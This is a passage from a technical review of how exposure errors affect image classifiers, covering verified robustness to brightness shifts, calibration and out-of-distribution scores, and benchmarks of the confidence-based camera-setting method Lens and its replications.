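where the same number $b$ goes onto every pixel. They attached one extra input to the network to carry $b$, and connected it to all the pixels with a weight of 1. A verifier, a program that reasons about the network's arithmetic without trying out individual values, then searched for any $b$ in the range that would change the class. If it reports that none exists, that is a proof, and it covers the infinitely many values between $-\beta$ and $\beta$. A proof for a wide range also settles every narrower one. By using such shortcuts, Elboher and colleagues skipped about 59 per cent of the queries on brightness and noise.

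The analysis finished in time for 1,097 pictures. With brightness shifts of up to 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the network's answer provably stayed the same on 1,073 of them. With shifts of up to 0.5, it did so on 958, or 87 per cent. Results were worse for contrast. When every pixel's distance from a fixed grey could shrink or grow by up to half, the answer provably stayed the same on 839 of the 1,145 pictures, and when that distance could change by up to 90 per cent, it did so on 241.

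Noise looked far more damaging than brightness changes. When every pixel could change independently by as little as 0.05, the verifier proved only 235 pictures safe and found an error for 325 others. Elboher and colleagues find this contrast reassuring because operators can reduce sensor noise but can't control the weather. But the comparison is uneven, because a brightness shift has one free number, while the noise has 1,024, one for each pixel, and the verifier can use the most damaging combination. Real sensor noise is random and rarely comes close to that combination.

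The formula also contains no ceiling. A shift of 0.5 turns a pixel of 0.8 into 1.3, a value that no picture file can hold. The proofs therefore cover some pictures that can't exist and leave out the clipped ones that an overexposed camera would deliver. This isn't a limit of the method in principle. Clipping at 1 can be written as

$$\min(z,1)=1-\max(1-z,\,0)$$

which uses the same operation, a maximum with zero, that the network already applies in its own layers. A verifier that handles those layers could handle a clipped input as well, at the price of more computation for each picture.

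## When unusual light lowers confidence and when errors stay confident

A classifier that gets an overexposed picture wrong does less harm if its confidence also drops, because the software around it can then withhold the answer, ask for another photograph or pass the picture to a person. If the confidence stays high, nothing signals the mistake. One line of research predicts that a network's confidence falls on unfamiliar pictures, while another predicts that it rises the further a picture is from the training data. Experiments support both predictions, though neither line of research set out to study exposure.

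### Confidence, calibration and out-of-distribution scores

A classifier has a confidence in each answer, but its calibration can only be measured over a set of answers, by comparing confidence with how often the answers are right. Suppose a classifier labels 100 overexposed photographs and gets 50 right. If its mean confidence is 0.7, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If its mean confidence is 0.4, it is underconfident by 10. The labels are the same in both cases, so the cases can't be distinguished by accuracy alone.

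A mean can hide a mismatch, too. Say the classifier gives half of the photographs a confidence of 0.8 and the other half 0.2, and gets 25 right in each half. Its mean confidence and its accuracy are both 50 per cent, yet the confidence carries no information about which answers to trust. The usual measure, the expected calibration error, therefore sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares the two quantities inside each bin. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, define it as

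$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{|B_j|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_j)-\mathrm{conf}(B_j)\big|$$

where $n$ is the number of pictures and $|B_j|$ the number in bin $j$. In the example, each half forms a bin with a gap of 0.3, so the error is 0.3. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, warn that the choice of bins can change the result and that small test sets make it unreliable. An alternative without bins is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which counts as 1 for the right class and 0 for every other.

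An out-of-distribution score is a number $g(x)$ that should be high for pictures the classifier can handle and low for the rest. The software accepts a picture if $g(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and rejects it otherwise. The oldest such score is the classifier's confidence, known as the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

A good score only has to rank right answers above wrong ones, so it can be good without being well calibrated, even when the score is the confidence itself. Suppose a classifier gets 50 of 100 pictures right, with a confidence of 0.4 in each right answer and 0.3 in each wrong one. It is underconfident by 15 points, but a threshold of 0.35 separates right from wrong perfectly. If its confidence were 0.5 for all 100 answers, it would be perfectly calibrated on this set, but no threshold could separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

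### Why unfamiliar light might lower confidence

The case for caution comes from Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They propose that as pictures become less like the training data, a network's output drifts towards one fixed value, whatever the picture shows. That value is the best constant answer to the training set:

$$f^{*}=\arg\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(f,y_i)$$

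Here $y_i$ are the $N$ training labels and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the penalty for errors that training is meant to reduce. The formula doesn't include the image, so $f^{*}$ is what a network should output when it can't see the image. For an ordinary classifier, $f^{*}$ gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. With 1,000 equally common classes, each gets 0.001, which is about as unsure as a classifier can be.

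The argument has five steps, in which $\phi(x)$ stands for the features that enter a layer and $W$ for the layer's weights.

1. Training leaves the weights of each layer responsive mainly to a few directions, the ones along which the features of training pictures lie.
2. The features of an unfamiliar picture line up less well with those directions.
3. The product $W\phi(x)$ is therefore smaller, and the loss compounds from layer to layer.
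4. By the last layers, little of the picture remains, and the biases dominate the output.
5. The biases, left to themselves, produce something close to $f^{*}$.

In the earlier example, halving logits of 4, 2 and 1 lowered the confidence from 0.84 to 0.63. If the logits shrink to a tenth of their original values and the biases add nothing, the confidence falls to 0.39, slightly above the one third expected from random guessing among three classes. The predicted class stays the same in this example, but unequal biases could change it.

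Kang and colleagues measured the steps on two small networks. One classified handwritten digits (MNIST), which they rotated by increasing amounts. The other classified 32-by-32-pixel photographs (CIFAR10), to which they added increasing noise. In the later layers, the average squared length of $W\phi(x)$ fell steadily with stronger rotation or noise, as did the share of the features that lay along the main directions of the weights. To test the last step, they calculated the network's output with the signal at a late layer set to zero, and it closely matched $f^{*}$. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet showed the same trends on sketches and on drawings, sculptures and other renditions of its classes.

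They also compared the outputs with the constant $f^{*}$ across eight datasets, including skin lesions photographed in other countries, household objects in several artistic styles, blurred faces and product reviews. The outputs generally moved closer to $f^{*}$ as the data became less familiar. Some of the networks predicted a quantity together with its uncertainty, and their predicted uncertainty grew on unfamiliar inputs, as $f^{*}$ requires, so the networks were not simply outputting smaller numbers.

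Exposure is nearly absent from this evidence. Only one of the tests, CIFAR10-C, includes brightness, as one of many kinds of synthetic damage, and Kang and colleagues give no separate result for it. They measured the shrinking features under rotation, noise and changes of artistic style. Their way of grading unfamiliarity also suits brightness poorly. They trained a simple classifier to tell the new pictures from the training pictures and treated its success as the degree of unfamiliarity. They concede that new pictures can be easy to tell from the training pictures and still easy to label, which is probably true of mildly brightened photographs.

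The input values give another reason for doubt. With the fixed normalisation described earlier, a picture filled with the average colour of the training set enters the network as zeros, so only the biases contribute to the output. Fog and low contrast push a photograph towards that grey, while exposure errors push it towards black or white. In the red channel, pure black enters as −2.12 and pure white as 2.25. The deeper features of a white picture may still shrink, but its input signal isn't weak.

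Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. Adversarial pictures, which an attacker alters slightly to cause an error, produced larger features than normal pictures and moved the output away from the constant. The other exception was a network that estimates people's ages from photographs of their faces. Blur moved its output towards the constant, but impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the picture, made its features larger and its age estimates higher. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven skin texture as wrinkles. Unusual light could have a similar effect if the damage resembles evidence for a class, as when a washed-out street looks like snow.

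If the drift does occur, a designer can put it to use. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward for each possible action: 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one, and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any given class is

$$\frac{1+9\times(-4)}{10}=-3.5$$

so the constant answer favours declining. As the pictures became noisier, the network declined more often, although nobody had trained it on noisy pictures. An ordinary classifier has no such option, and its drift ends in a low-confidence guess.

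### Why scaling a picture can raise confidence

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove the opposite prediction in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Their theorem covers networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the operation described earlier that sets negative values to zero. If all the values of almost any picture $x$ are multiplied by a factor $\alpha$, the network's confidence in some class approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows without limit.

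The proof rests on the shape of the function that such a network computes. Each unit is either on or off, and as long as no unit switches, the logits change in straight lines. The space of possible inputs therefore divides into a finite number of regions, each convex, inside which the network is a plain linear formula. The pictures $\alpha x$ lie on a straight ray that starts at black. A straight line can't leave a convex region and come back, so the ray crosses finitely many regions and then stays in the last one for good. There, the logit of class $k$ is

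$$f_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\,\langle v_k,x\rangle+a_k$$

with fixed $v_k$ and $a_k$. The class with the largest $\langle v_k,x\rangle$ gains on all the others in proportion to $\alpha$, and softmax turns a growing lead into near-certainty. For two classes whose logits differ by $0.2\alpha-1$, the confidence is 0.5 at $\alpha=5$, 0.95 at $\alpha=20$ and 0.9999 at $\alpha=50$.

The theorem requires the $v_k$ to differ between classes, as they do in practically any trained network. Rescaling the output does not help, because dividing the logits by a constant only slows the rise in confidence. Some classifiers do not have this problem. The paper proves that radial basis function networks, which compare an input with stored examples, approach equal probabilities for all classes far from their training data.

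The paper notes that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because their pixel values lie between 0 and 1. It therefore doesn't predict confident errors in bright light. A longer exposure multiplies linear pixel values by $\alpha$, as the theorem requires, but only until the brightest values clip. After that, the other values continue to rise and the image leaves the straight ray that the proof depends on.

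Hein and colleagues also tested a clipped version. They took images of random noise, searched for the smallest scaling factor $\alpha$ at which a network was 99.9 per cent confident, and then clipped the scaled values to the range from 0 to 1. Apart from the random content, this is the formula for overexposure. Because the noise is uniform, the share of values that reach the ceiling is $1-1/\alpha$.

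| Training pictures | Median $\alpha$ | Values at the ceiling at that $\alpha$ | Clipped pictures with confidence above 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1.5 | 33% | 98.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.1 | 96% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes of photographs) | 8.1 | 88% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes of photographs) | 9.9 | 90% | 99.8% |

Keeping pixels within valid bounds evidently doesn't prevent confident but meaningless predictions. However, the search chose each factor for the confidence it produced, and overexposed photographs keep smooth regions and outlines that noise lacks. The table shows what can happen with valid images, but not how often it happens with images from a camera.

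The same networks also show that confidence can fall and still be far too high. The CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.95 on its own test pictures and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which it could only get wrong because its classes are things like ships and frogs. This drop is in the direction Kang and colleagues describe, but 0.80 is still far above the 0.1 that blind guessing among ten classes would justify.

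### When every scene turns white

Clipping leads to a limiting case that needs no assumption about the network at all. Let the gain $r$ grow, and follow a single pixel value $X_i$:

$$\lim_{r\to\infty}\min(rX_i,\,1)=\begin{cases}1 & X_i>0\\ 0 & X_i=0\end{cases}$$

Multiplying the stored values in an 8-bit image by 255 raises every value above zero to the maximum, because the smallest of them is 1. If no value was zero, the image becomes completely white. A picture of a teapot and one of a fire engine can therefore become the same input, and the network gives both the class and confidence it gives any white picture.

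On a test set with $K$ equally common classes, that one answer is right $1/K$ of the time. The classifier's confidence is the largest of $K$ probabilities that add up to 1, so it can't be lower than $1/K$. The classifier is therefore overconfident unless it spreads its probability evenly, in which case it is exactly calibrated. ImageNet-ES, the set of photographs recaptured in the studio, has 200 classes, so accuracy would be 0.5 per cent. A network with a confidence of 0.02 on a white image would be overconfident by 1.5 percentage points, and one with a confidence of 0.9 would be overconfident by 89.5.

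Whether a white picture gets low or high confidence depends on the network. The drift argument suggests low confidence if white pictures produce weak features, and the scaling theorem doesn't predict either outcome. A network trained on many objects against white backgrounds might well treat white as evidence for one of them. The noise experiment produced examples close to both outcomes. For the ordinary SVHN network, typically 96 per cent of the pixel values were at the maximum, so the pictures were nearly white, and almost all of them got more than 95 per cent confidence.

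Hein and colleagues also trained networks to be unsure about noise, including the variants of each noise picture that raised confidence most. For the MNIST network trained this way, the median scaling factor was about $3\times10^{15}$, which turns any value above zero white. Practically none of its clipped pictures exceeded 95 per cent confidence, so the network must give plain white a confidence below that level. With SVHN, however, half of the clipped pictures still exceeded 95 per cent after this training.

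Underexposure has a similar limit. As $r$ approaches zero, the signal from every scene approaches black, though sensor noise keeps the pictures slightly different. A classifier that standardises each picture by its own mean and spread, as the droplet sorter did, converts plain white and plain black pictures to the same input, all zeros, provided that the software avoids dividing by a spread of zero.

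Few photographs reach that extreme. Before that point, the order in which pixels clip depends on the scene, and the algebra does not imply that confidence rises or falls steadily. Measurement is the only way to find out how ordinary degrees of damage affect confidence.

### Calibration as the damage increases

Hekler and colleagues tested six classifiers on ImageNet-C, using 19 kinds of image damage at five strengths, and found that the effect on calibration depends on the network. Averaged over the kinds of damage, calibration error rose with every step in strength for three older designs (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer), but it fell for three later ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). For years, the standard finding had been that neural networks are overconfident and become more so as images get worse.

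The later networks started out underconfident and didn't become more reliable in bad conditions. On undamaged pictures, ConvNeXt was right 86.2 per cent of the time and had a calibration error of 0.094, so if all of that error was underconfidence, its mean confidence was about 77 per cent. Damage lowers accuracy faster than it lowers confidence. If accuracy fell to 70 per cent and confidence to 66, the gap would shrink from 9 points to 4, while the classifier made about twice as many mistakes. A classifier can therefore have a small calibration error under poor light even though its accuracy has dropped sharply.

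This also complicates the simplest repair, temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number $T$, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on familiar pictures. It never changes the predicted class. For ConvNeXt on undamaged pictures, it reduced the calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016. But an underconfident network needs a $T$ below 1, which sharpens its probabilities. With $T=0.5$, for example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 give a confidence of 0.98 instead of 0.84. The same sharpening then applies to damaged pictures, where the lower confidence had helped somewhat. For EVA, temperature scaling raised the calibration error by 0.018 at the fourth level of damage and by 0.034 at the fifth.

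The favourable trend disappeared when Hekler and colleagues retrained such networks on photographs of skin lesions and damaged the pictures in 15 ways, including brightness changes. Calibration error grew along with the error rate for every design, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They attribute the better behaviour on ImageNet to training on huge numbers of similar pictures, but they didn't test this separately. Their figures are averages over noise, blur, weather and other kinds of damage, so exposure errors alone might have a different effect, particularly mild ones that reduce accuracy only slightly.

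Synthetic damage may also be a poor guide to real changes, a concern Roschewitz and colleagues raise about most earlier work on calibration. They trained 420 models on eight tasks with real differences between training and test pictures, such as another scanner, another hospital's staining method or another region's wildlife cameras. Networks that started from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, and averaging the predictions of several networks also helped. For a single network, the most effective step was to include a few unrelated photographs of textures in the data used to adjust its confidence. Steps that improved calibration on the changed pictures often worsened it on the familiar ones, so adjusting a classifier for bad light may make its confidence less reliable in good light. None of the eight tasks varies exposure by itself,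 though a new scanner or camera often changes brightness along with other things.

### Which photographs a classifier should decline

Calibration describes a set of answers, but a working system has to decide whether to accept or decline each photograph. Out-of-distribution scores are meant for that decision. Most were developed for semantic shift, where the system should always decline. Researchers have disagreed about whether a detector should accept all pictures with covariate shift or reject them all.

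Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, show that both policies are wasteful. On ImageNet-R, a collection of artistic renditions, a standard ResNet-50 classified 36.2 per cent of the pictures correctly, and a ResNet-50 from CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions, classified 60.6 per cent correctly. Rejecting everything would discard those right answers, while accepting everything would let through 64 errors per 100 pictures from the first network and 39 from the second. They propose a model-specific definition instead. For a classifier $f$ and a picture $x$ whose true class is $y$, the correct decision is

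$$z=\begin{cases}+1\ (\text{accept}) & f(x)=y\\ -1\ (\text{reject}) & f(x)\neq y\end{cases}$$

The same dark photograph can thus be acceptable for one classifier and out-of-distribution for another. Pictures of unknown objects always fall under "reject" because no available label is right, and so do familiar pictures that the classifier gets wrong.

The definition depends on whether the network's answer is correct, not on whether the image supports it, so it can be impossible to satisfy at extreme exposures. Suppose a network answers "teapot" to plain white. A detector must then accept a completely white photograph of a teapot and reject a completely white photograph of a fire engine. Because the two inputs are identical, no score can separate them. This matters little at moderate exposures, where lucky guesses are rare.

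Baek and colleagues applied both approaches to ImageNet-ES, with EfficientNet-B0 as the classifier. If all photographs in strange light counted as familiar, or all as unfamiliar, the scores of the recaptured photographs should bunch at one end of the scale. Three scores cleanly separated ordinary pictures from pictures of textures, which belong to no class, but the recaptured photographs spread over the entire range between the two. This spread is expected because the set runs from almost undamaged pictures to almost featureless ones, and it supports a definition that sorts the photographs individually.

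Baek and colleagues then compared five scores under the model-specific definition. MSP is plain confidence. ODIN softens the probabilities and slightly alters the picture before measuring confidence. ReAct and ASH trim the network's internal features before computing a score. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how much of a picture's features lies outside the main directions of the training features. For each of the 54 combinations of manual setting and lamps, they averaged each score over the 1,000 pictures and compared the average with accuracy.

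The two oldest methods, MSP and ODIN, tracked accuracy reasonably well, and better than the newer ones. ViM was the most troubling because its scores rose rapidly as accuracy approached zero, so it accepted many photographs that the classifier got wrong. Baek and colleagues attribute this to ViM's inability to recognise features that were absent from training. The shrinking features that Kang and colleagues measured suggest a more specific possible explanation, since small features can have only a small component outside the usual directions. Measuring the features at the settings with the lowest accuracy would test this.

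An average over 1,000 pictures can follow accuracy even if the score sorts individual pictures badly, so the second comparison is more informative. It used the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of accepted pictures that the classifier got right) and recall $R$ (the share of right answers that the detector accepted):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a classifier gets 600 of 1,000 photographs right, and the detector accepts 500, of which 450 are right, then $P$ is 0.9, $R$ is 0.75 and $F_1$ is 0.82. $F_1$ depends on how many photographs the classifier gets right, so it tends to be low at terrible settings for every method. Comparisons at the same setting avoid this problem because they use the same photographs for every method, and in them MSP, ODIN and ReAct consistently beat ViM and ASH.

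On five collections of objects from unknown classes, the ranking reversed and ViM did best. Baek and colleagues suggest that years of work on recognising unknown objects may have made detectors worse at noticing when a known object is badly lit. They report these results in detail for only one small classifier, but Averly and Chao found much the same with other networks and other shifts. Of the five scores Averly and Chao compared, MSP was generally the best at separating right answers from wrong ones, both on familiar pictures and on sketches and renditions. Their explanation is that training pushes up the probability of the correct class, so a low maximum probability is a direct sign of doubt, whereas the other scores mix wrong answers with right ones.

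They also found that when a classifier was more accurate on shifted pictures, its errors were usually easier to detect. The classifiers that lose the most accuracy in bad light are therefore probably also the ones whose errors are hardest to detect. One exception was a ResNet-50 with a newer training recipe, which was more accurate than many others on familiar pictures but made errors on those pictures that were harder to detect.

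### Scores that depend on colour and brightness

A score may also respond to the wrong property of an unusual picture. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 detection methods on medical and industrial pictures containing foreign objects such as ink marks. Most methods detected an object better when it resembled something in the picture, the opposite of what one would expect. In a classifier of skin lesions, which are reddish, the widely used Mahalanobis score had a 31.5 per cent higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random unusual picture as stranger than a random ordinary one.

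Brightness has the same effect as colour. Anthony and colleagues trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright, then added a square covering 1 per cent of the picture at a random position. When they changed the square from very bright to very dark, the AUROC for detecting it fell by 6.31 per cent on average. They then trained new networks on the same pictures with the heart darkened. These networks made dark squares easier to detect, and AUROC fell by 4.28 per cent when the square changed from very dark to very bright. The squares were the same in both experiments, so the difference must come from the features the networks had learned to use.

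This is good evidence that a score doesn't simply measure how unusual the light is. But it concerns small objects, whereas an exposure error changes the whole picture, including the part the network relies on. It is still unknown whether an overexposed photograph is harder to flag when its subject is dark.

Methods that use a network's inner features were affected most. On the skin pictures, their AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 percentage points when the foreign object differed in colour from the lesion, compared with 1.5 points for methods based mainly on the network's output. Anthony and colleagues attribute this to many feature-based methods giving little weight to directions in which the training features already vary a lot. Differences in the objects' colour tended to lie along those directions, so a large change of colour had little effect on their results.

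The steadier methods weren't always better. For colour charts that resembled the lesions, the best feature-based method reached an AUROC of 97 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for the best output-based one. For charts of other colours, the figures were 96 and 77 per cent. For dissimilar ink, the best method in each group reached about 75 per cent.

Randomly varying brightness, contrast and saturation during training narrowed the gap between ink colours for some methods and widened it for others, and the strong version lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 5.5 points. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions from the features before computing the score worked better, narrowing the gap for several feature-based methods. Anthony and colleagues identified those directions using the colour charts.

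## Choosing the exposure that makes a classifier most confident

Confidence was one of the better scores for deciding which photographs a classifier should decline. If the camera can take more photographs, software can also compare several exposures of one scene and keep the one with the highest confidence. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek and colleagues built such a system, called Lens, which adjusts the camera and leaves the network unchanged. Lens helps only if confidence ranks the exposures of a scene correctly and auto exposure leaves room for improvement, and neither condition holds everywhere.

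### How Lens picks a photograph

For each scene, Lens goes through three steps.

1. The camera photographs the scene at several combinations of ISO, shutter time and aperture.
2. The classifier processes all the photographs in one batch and returns a class and a confidence for each.
3. Lens keeps the photograph with the highest confidence and uses the class predicted for it.

If $P$ is the set of candidate settings, $x_p$ the photograph taken at setting $p$, and $f$ the network's logits, the chosen setting is

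$$\hat p=\arg\max_{p\in P}\ \Big[\max_c\ \mathrm{softmax}\big(f(x_p)\big)_c\Big]$$

The formula needs no correct label and no extra training, so it works with any classifier that outputs probabilities.

The obvious cost is time. With the 27 manual settings of the ImageNet-ES test set, Baek and colleagues give a capture time of 2.41 seconds per scene, which matches the sum of the shutter times:

$$9\times\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac1{60}+\tfrac1{1000}\right)\approx 2.41$$

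They tried three ways of limiting the candidates. The first draws settings at random. The second divides the range of settings into blocks and draws from each to avoid near-duplicates, but with fewer than eight candidates it uses a single block, which is the same as drawing at random. The third takes the settings with the shortest shutter times.

The 18 fastest settings need a total of 0.16 seconds of shutter time. With these, EfficientNet-B0 classified 78.6 per cent of pictures shown on a screen correctly, compared with 77.8 per cent with all 27 settings. On printed pictures, which reflect far less light than a screen emits, using the 18 fastest instead of all 27 lowered its accuracy from 39.6 to 31.4 per cent. Using only the nine fastest, all at 1/1,000 of a second, lowered it to 4.9 per cent. A shortlist of fast settings therefore has to suit the available light.

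A real camera also needs time to change its settings. Kim, Yang and Kim (2026) measured an average of 59 milliseconds per frame for this in *ADEPT*, a study of cameras on robots. At that rate, 18 changes would add more than a second.

### Printed pictures under six kinds of light

Because a screen makes its own light, Baek and colleagues printed the 1,000 ImageNet-ES test pictures on A4 sheets of PVC for a second dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse. They attached each sheet to a board in a dark studio, 28 centimetres from the camera, and lit it with two lamps in six combinations of brightness and direction. They left out the option with both lamps off because it produced black photographs. With 27 manual settings and five automatic shots, this gives

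$$1{,}000\times6\times(27+5)=192{,}000$$

photographs. The table shows the average accuracy of twelve classifiers, which scored 90.7 per cent on the original files.

| How the exposure is chosen | Screen (ImageNet-ES) | Prints (ImageNet-ES Diverse) |
|---|---|---|
| Auto exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| Random manual setting | 65.6% | 21.4% |
| One fixed setting, chosen in hindsight | 73.4% | 58.3% |
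| Lens, all 27 candidates | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| Best setting for each picture, in hindsight | 95.4% | 77.3% |

Lens beat auto exposure by about 26 points on both datasets. On the screen, choosing a setting for each scene scored 12 points higher than using one fixed setting, but on prints it scored only 1.5 points higher. Baek and colleagues picked the fixed setting as a compromise across both datasets, so the best fixed setting for prints alone would score at least the 58.3 per cent that the compromise scored on them. Most of the gain on prints therefore came from avoiding auto exposure, and little of it required measuring confidence for each scene.

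Baek and colleagues also report that Lens can make up for a fifty-fold difference in network size. On prints, EfficientNet-B3 scored 55.7 per cent with Lens, while the larger OpenCLIP-h scored 45.5 per cent with auto exposure. OpenCLIP-h scored 74.4 per cent when it also used Lens.

### When the most confident photograph is wrong

Suppose a classifier labels three exposures of a teapot. It answers "teapot" with a confidence of 0.62 for the first and 0.55 for the second, but "snowplough" with 0.71 for the third, which is badly overexposed. Lens keeps the third, because a wrong answer overrides every correct one for a scene if it has the highest confidence. This can happen even when the classifier is well calibrated over thousands of pictures, because calibration describes average behaviour, and Lens uses only the most confident answer for each scene.

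Adding candidates therefore raises the chance that at least one photograph is good, but it also gives the classifier more opportunities for a confident error. If each of ten poor exposures had an independent 5 per cent chance of producing a wrong answer with more confidence than the best correct one, a wrong photograph would be chosen $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40 per cent, of the time. Real exposures of one scene are not independent, so the true figure would usually be lower. Such errors may explain EfficientNet-B0's slight drop on the screen, from 78.6 per cent with 18 candidates to 77.8 per cent with all 27.

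Baek and colleagues also tried choosing the setting by out-of-distribution scores instead of confidence. On ImageNet-ES, with four networks, confidence beat ViM, ReAct, ASH and a nearest-neighbour score by an average of 20.7 points of accuracy. Several of those scores gave almost exactly the accuracy of the best fixed setting, which is what would happen if they picked that setting for nearly every picture. Entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes, worked as well as confidence. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that overconfidence can make Lens choose a poor setting, especially with poorly calibrated networks.

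### Auto exposure in four new set-ups

Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) tested the second premise in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* by repeating the experiment with their own equipment. They drew 20 of the 1,000 pictures at random, printed them on vinyl, and photographed them under a studio lamp at five brightness levels. They used the same 27 manual settings, plus three automatic shots, and tested the same twelve classifiers.

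Yuan and colleagues varied how large the picture appeared in the frame. In the small prints, each pixel of the original file became one dot at 600 dots per inch, so a picture 500 pixels wide measured about 2 centimetres on a white page. The large prints were 13 centimetres wide. They photographed both sizes first with a wide view and then zoomed in. The crop widths in the table are for one picture whose original is 500 pixels wide.

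| Set-up | Crop width (pixels) | Auto exposure | Lens | Best fixed setting | Best setting per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released benchmark, same 20 pictures | 278 | 28.43% | 49.03% | 51.46% | 74.58% |
| Small print, wide view | 310 | 53.89% | 52.33% | 55.17% | 79.17% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 840 | 60.94% | 59.50% | 60.50% | 81.33% |
| Large print, wide view | 1,925 | 86.31% | 85.08% | 86.67% | 94.67% |
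| Large print, zoomed in | 5,185 | 87.61% | 87.00% | 87.25% | 95.75% |
| Real objects | – | 62.50% | 51.39% | 54.86% | 97.92% |

Lens led auto exposure by more than 20 points on the released photographs, but auto exposure led by 0.6 to 1.6 points in each of the four new set-ups. With 20 pictures, these margins are too small to show that auto exposure is better, but they show that the large advantage of Lens depends on how the experimenters took the photographs. Auto exposure also came within 1.3 points of the best fixed manual setting in all four set-ups, so it was a reasonable choice for these classifiers.

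In every new set-up, EfficientNet-B0 gained between 2 and 9 points from Lens, while DINOv2-g, the largest network, lost 4 or 5. Lens may still help a small classifier even when it doesn't help on average.

Yuan and colleagues consider several explanations for the difference between the released benchmark and their own photographs:

- **Printing and lost detail.** The released crops look blurrier than the new ones and show less texture. The print size, the printer, the focus or later resizing could be responsible.
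- **Metering area.** A camera's light meter may average over a large part of the frame. If most of that is white paper, the camera reduces the exposure to keep the paper from becoming too bright, and a small picture in the middle comes out dark. The automatic shots in the released dataset do often look dark.
- **Lighting.** The two studios used different lamps, although neither description suggests light that would be especially difficult for auto exposure.
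- **The camera.** The original team used a Canon and the new one a Sony. Their metering, automatic ISO, tone curves and JPEG processing may all differ.

Yuan and colleagues didn't isolate any of these causes, but their results narrow the possibilities. Enlarging the print while keeping the same wide view raised the accuracy of both methods by more than 32 points but didn't give Lens an advantage, so print size strongly affects how hard the test is without explaining Lens's lead. Auto exposure did well on the small print in the wide view, which had much the same crop size and white surroundings as the released benchmark. A small picture on a white page therefore can't alone explain the original result, unless the two cameras meter such a page differently. Checking that would require the original uncropped photographs and their exposure records.

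### Four real objects, and the trouble with hindsight

Every test so far photographed existing pictures, so Yuan and colleagues added a pilot study with scale models of a dog, two cars and a frog. They placed each model against black cloth and lit it in turn with weak reflected light, from the front, and from behind. Classification was correct 62.50 per cent of the time with auto exposure and 51.39 per cent with Lens.

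The study is small. Each of the twelve classifiers made 12 decisions, one for each combination of object and light, so the 11-point difference comes to 16 of 144 decisions. These decisions are not independent, because every classifier worked from photographs of the same four objects. The result shows that the advantage of Lens does not always carry over to real objects, but it is weak evidence of how often Lens would lose. Lens also chose from 288 manual settings here instead of 27, which gave it many more chances to find a confident error.

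The hindsight score of 97.92 per cent seems to promise a great deal to a better controller. Yuan and colleagues, like Baek and colleagues, treat such scores as a sign of how much sensor control could still gain. They are valid upper limits, but they overstate what a controller could reach, because whoever computes them already knows the label and counts a scene as solved if any one of the photographs got the right answer. If each attempt has a chance $q$ of being right by luck, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one lucky hit in $n$ attempts is

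$$1-(1-q)^n$$

Random guessing among the 200 classes of ImageNet-ES would be right 0.5 per cent of the time. With 27 guesses per picture, its hindsight score, the share of pictures with at least one correct guess, would be 12.7 per cent.

The effect is much stronger in the pilot. The classifiers chose among 1,000 classes, and Yuan and colleagues accepted any of 118 dog classes for the dog, 12 car classes for the cars and three frog classes for the frog. Blind guessing would be right 3.6 per cent of the time on average, but with 288 guesses per object, its hindsight score would be about 88 per cent. Luck adds less to the scores of real classifiers, because they tend to repeat the same answer at neighbouring exposures. Even so, a hindsight score near 98 per cent is weak evidence of what a controller without the label could achieve.

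On the recaptured pictures in ImageNet-ES, choosing the best setting for each picture gave 95.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 90.7 per cent on the original files. Some recaptures may suit a classifier better than the original file, but the comparison favours them because each picture had 27 recaptures and only one original. Choosing the single best fixed setting inflates accuracy much less in the large datasets, because that setting has to work for thousands of photographs at once.

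Results that depend on choosing the best setting in hindsight can easily be mistaken for what a classifier will achieve in practice. In *AI Should Sense Better, Not Just Scale Bigger*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2025) argue that AI research should put more effort into controlling sensors. As evidence, they write that "with ideal sensor adaptation" EfficientNet-B0 can surpass OpenCLIP-h. That claim refers to the studio comparison described earlier, in which "ideal" meant the best setting in hindsight.

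### Auto exposure on a moving camera

Auto exposure has a clearer weakness when the camera moves in dim light, because it lengthens the shutter time, which blurs the picture. In *Artificial Tripartite Intelligence*, Choi, Park and Kim (2026) mounted a phone on a small car and drove it for 50 laps past each of eight kinds of object.

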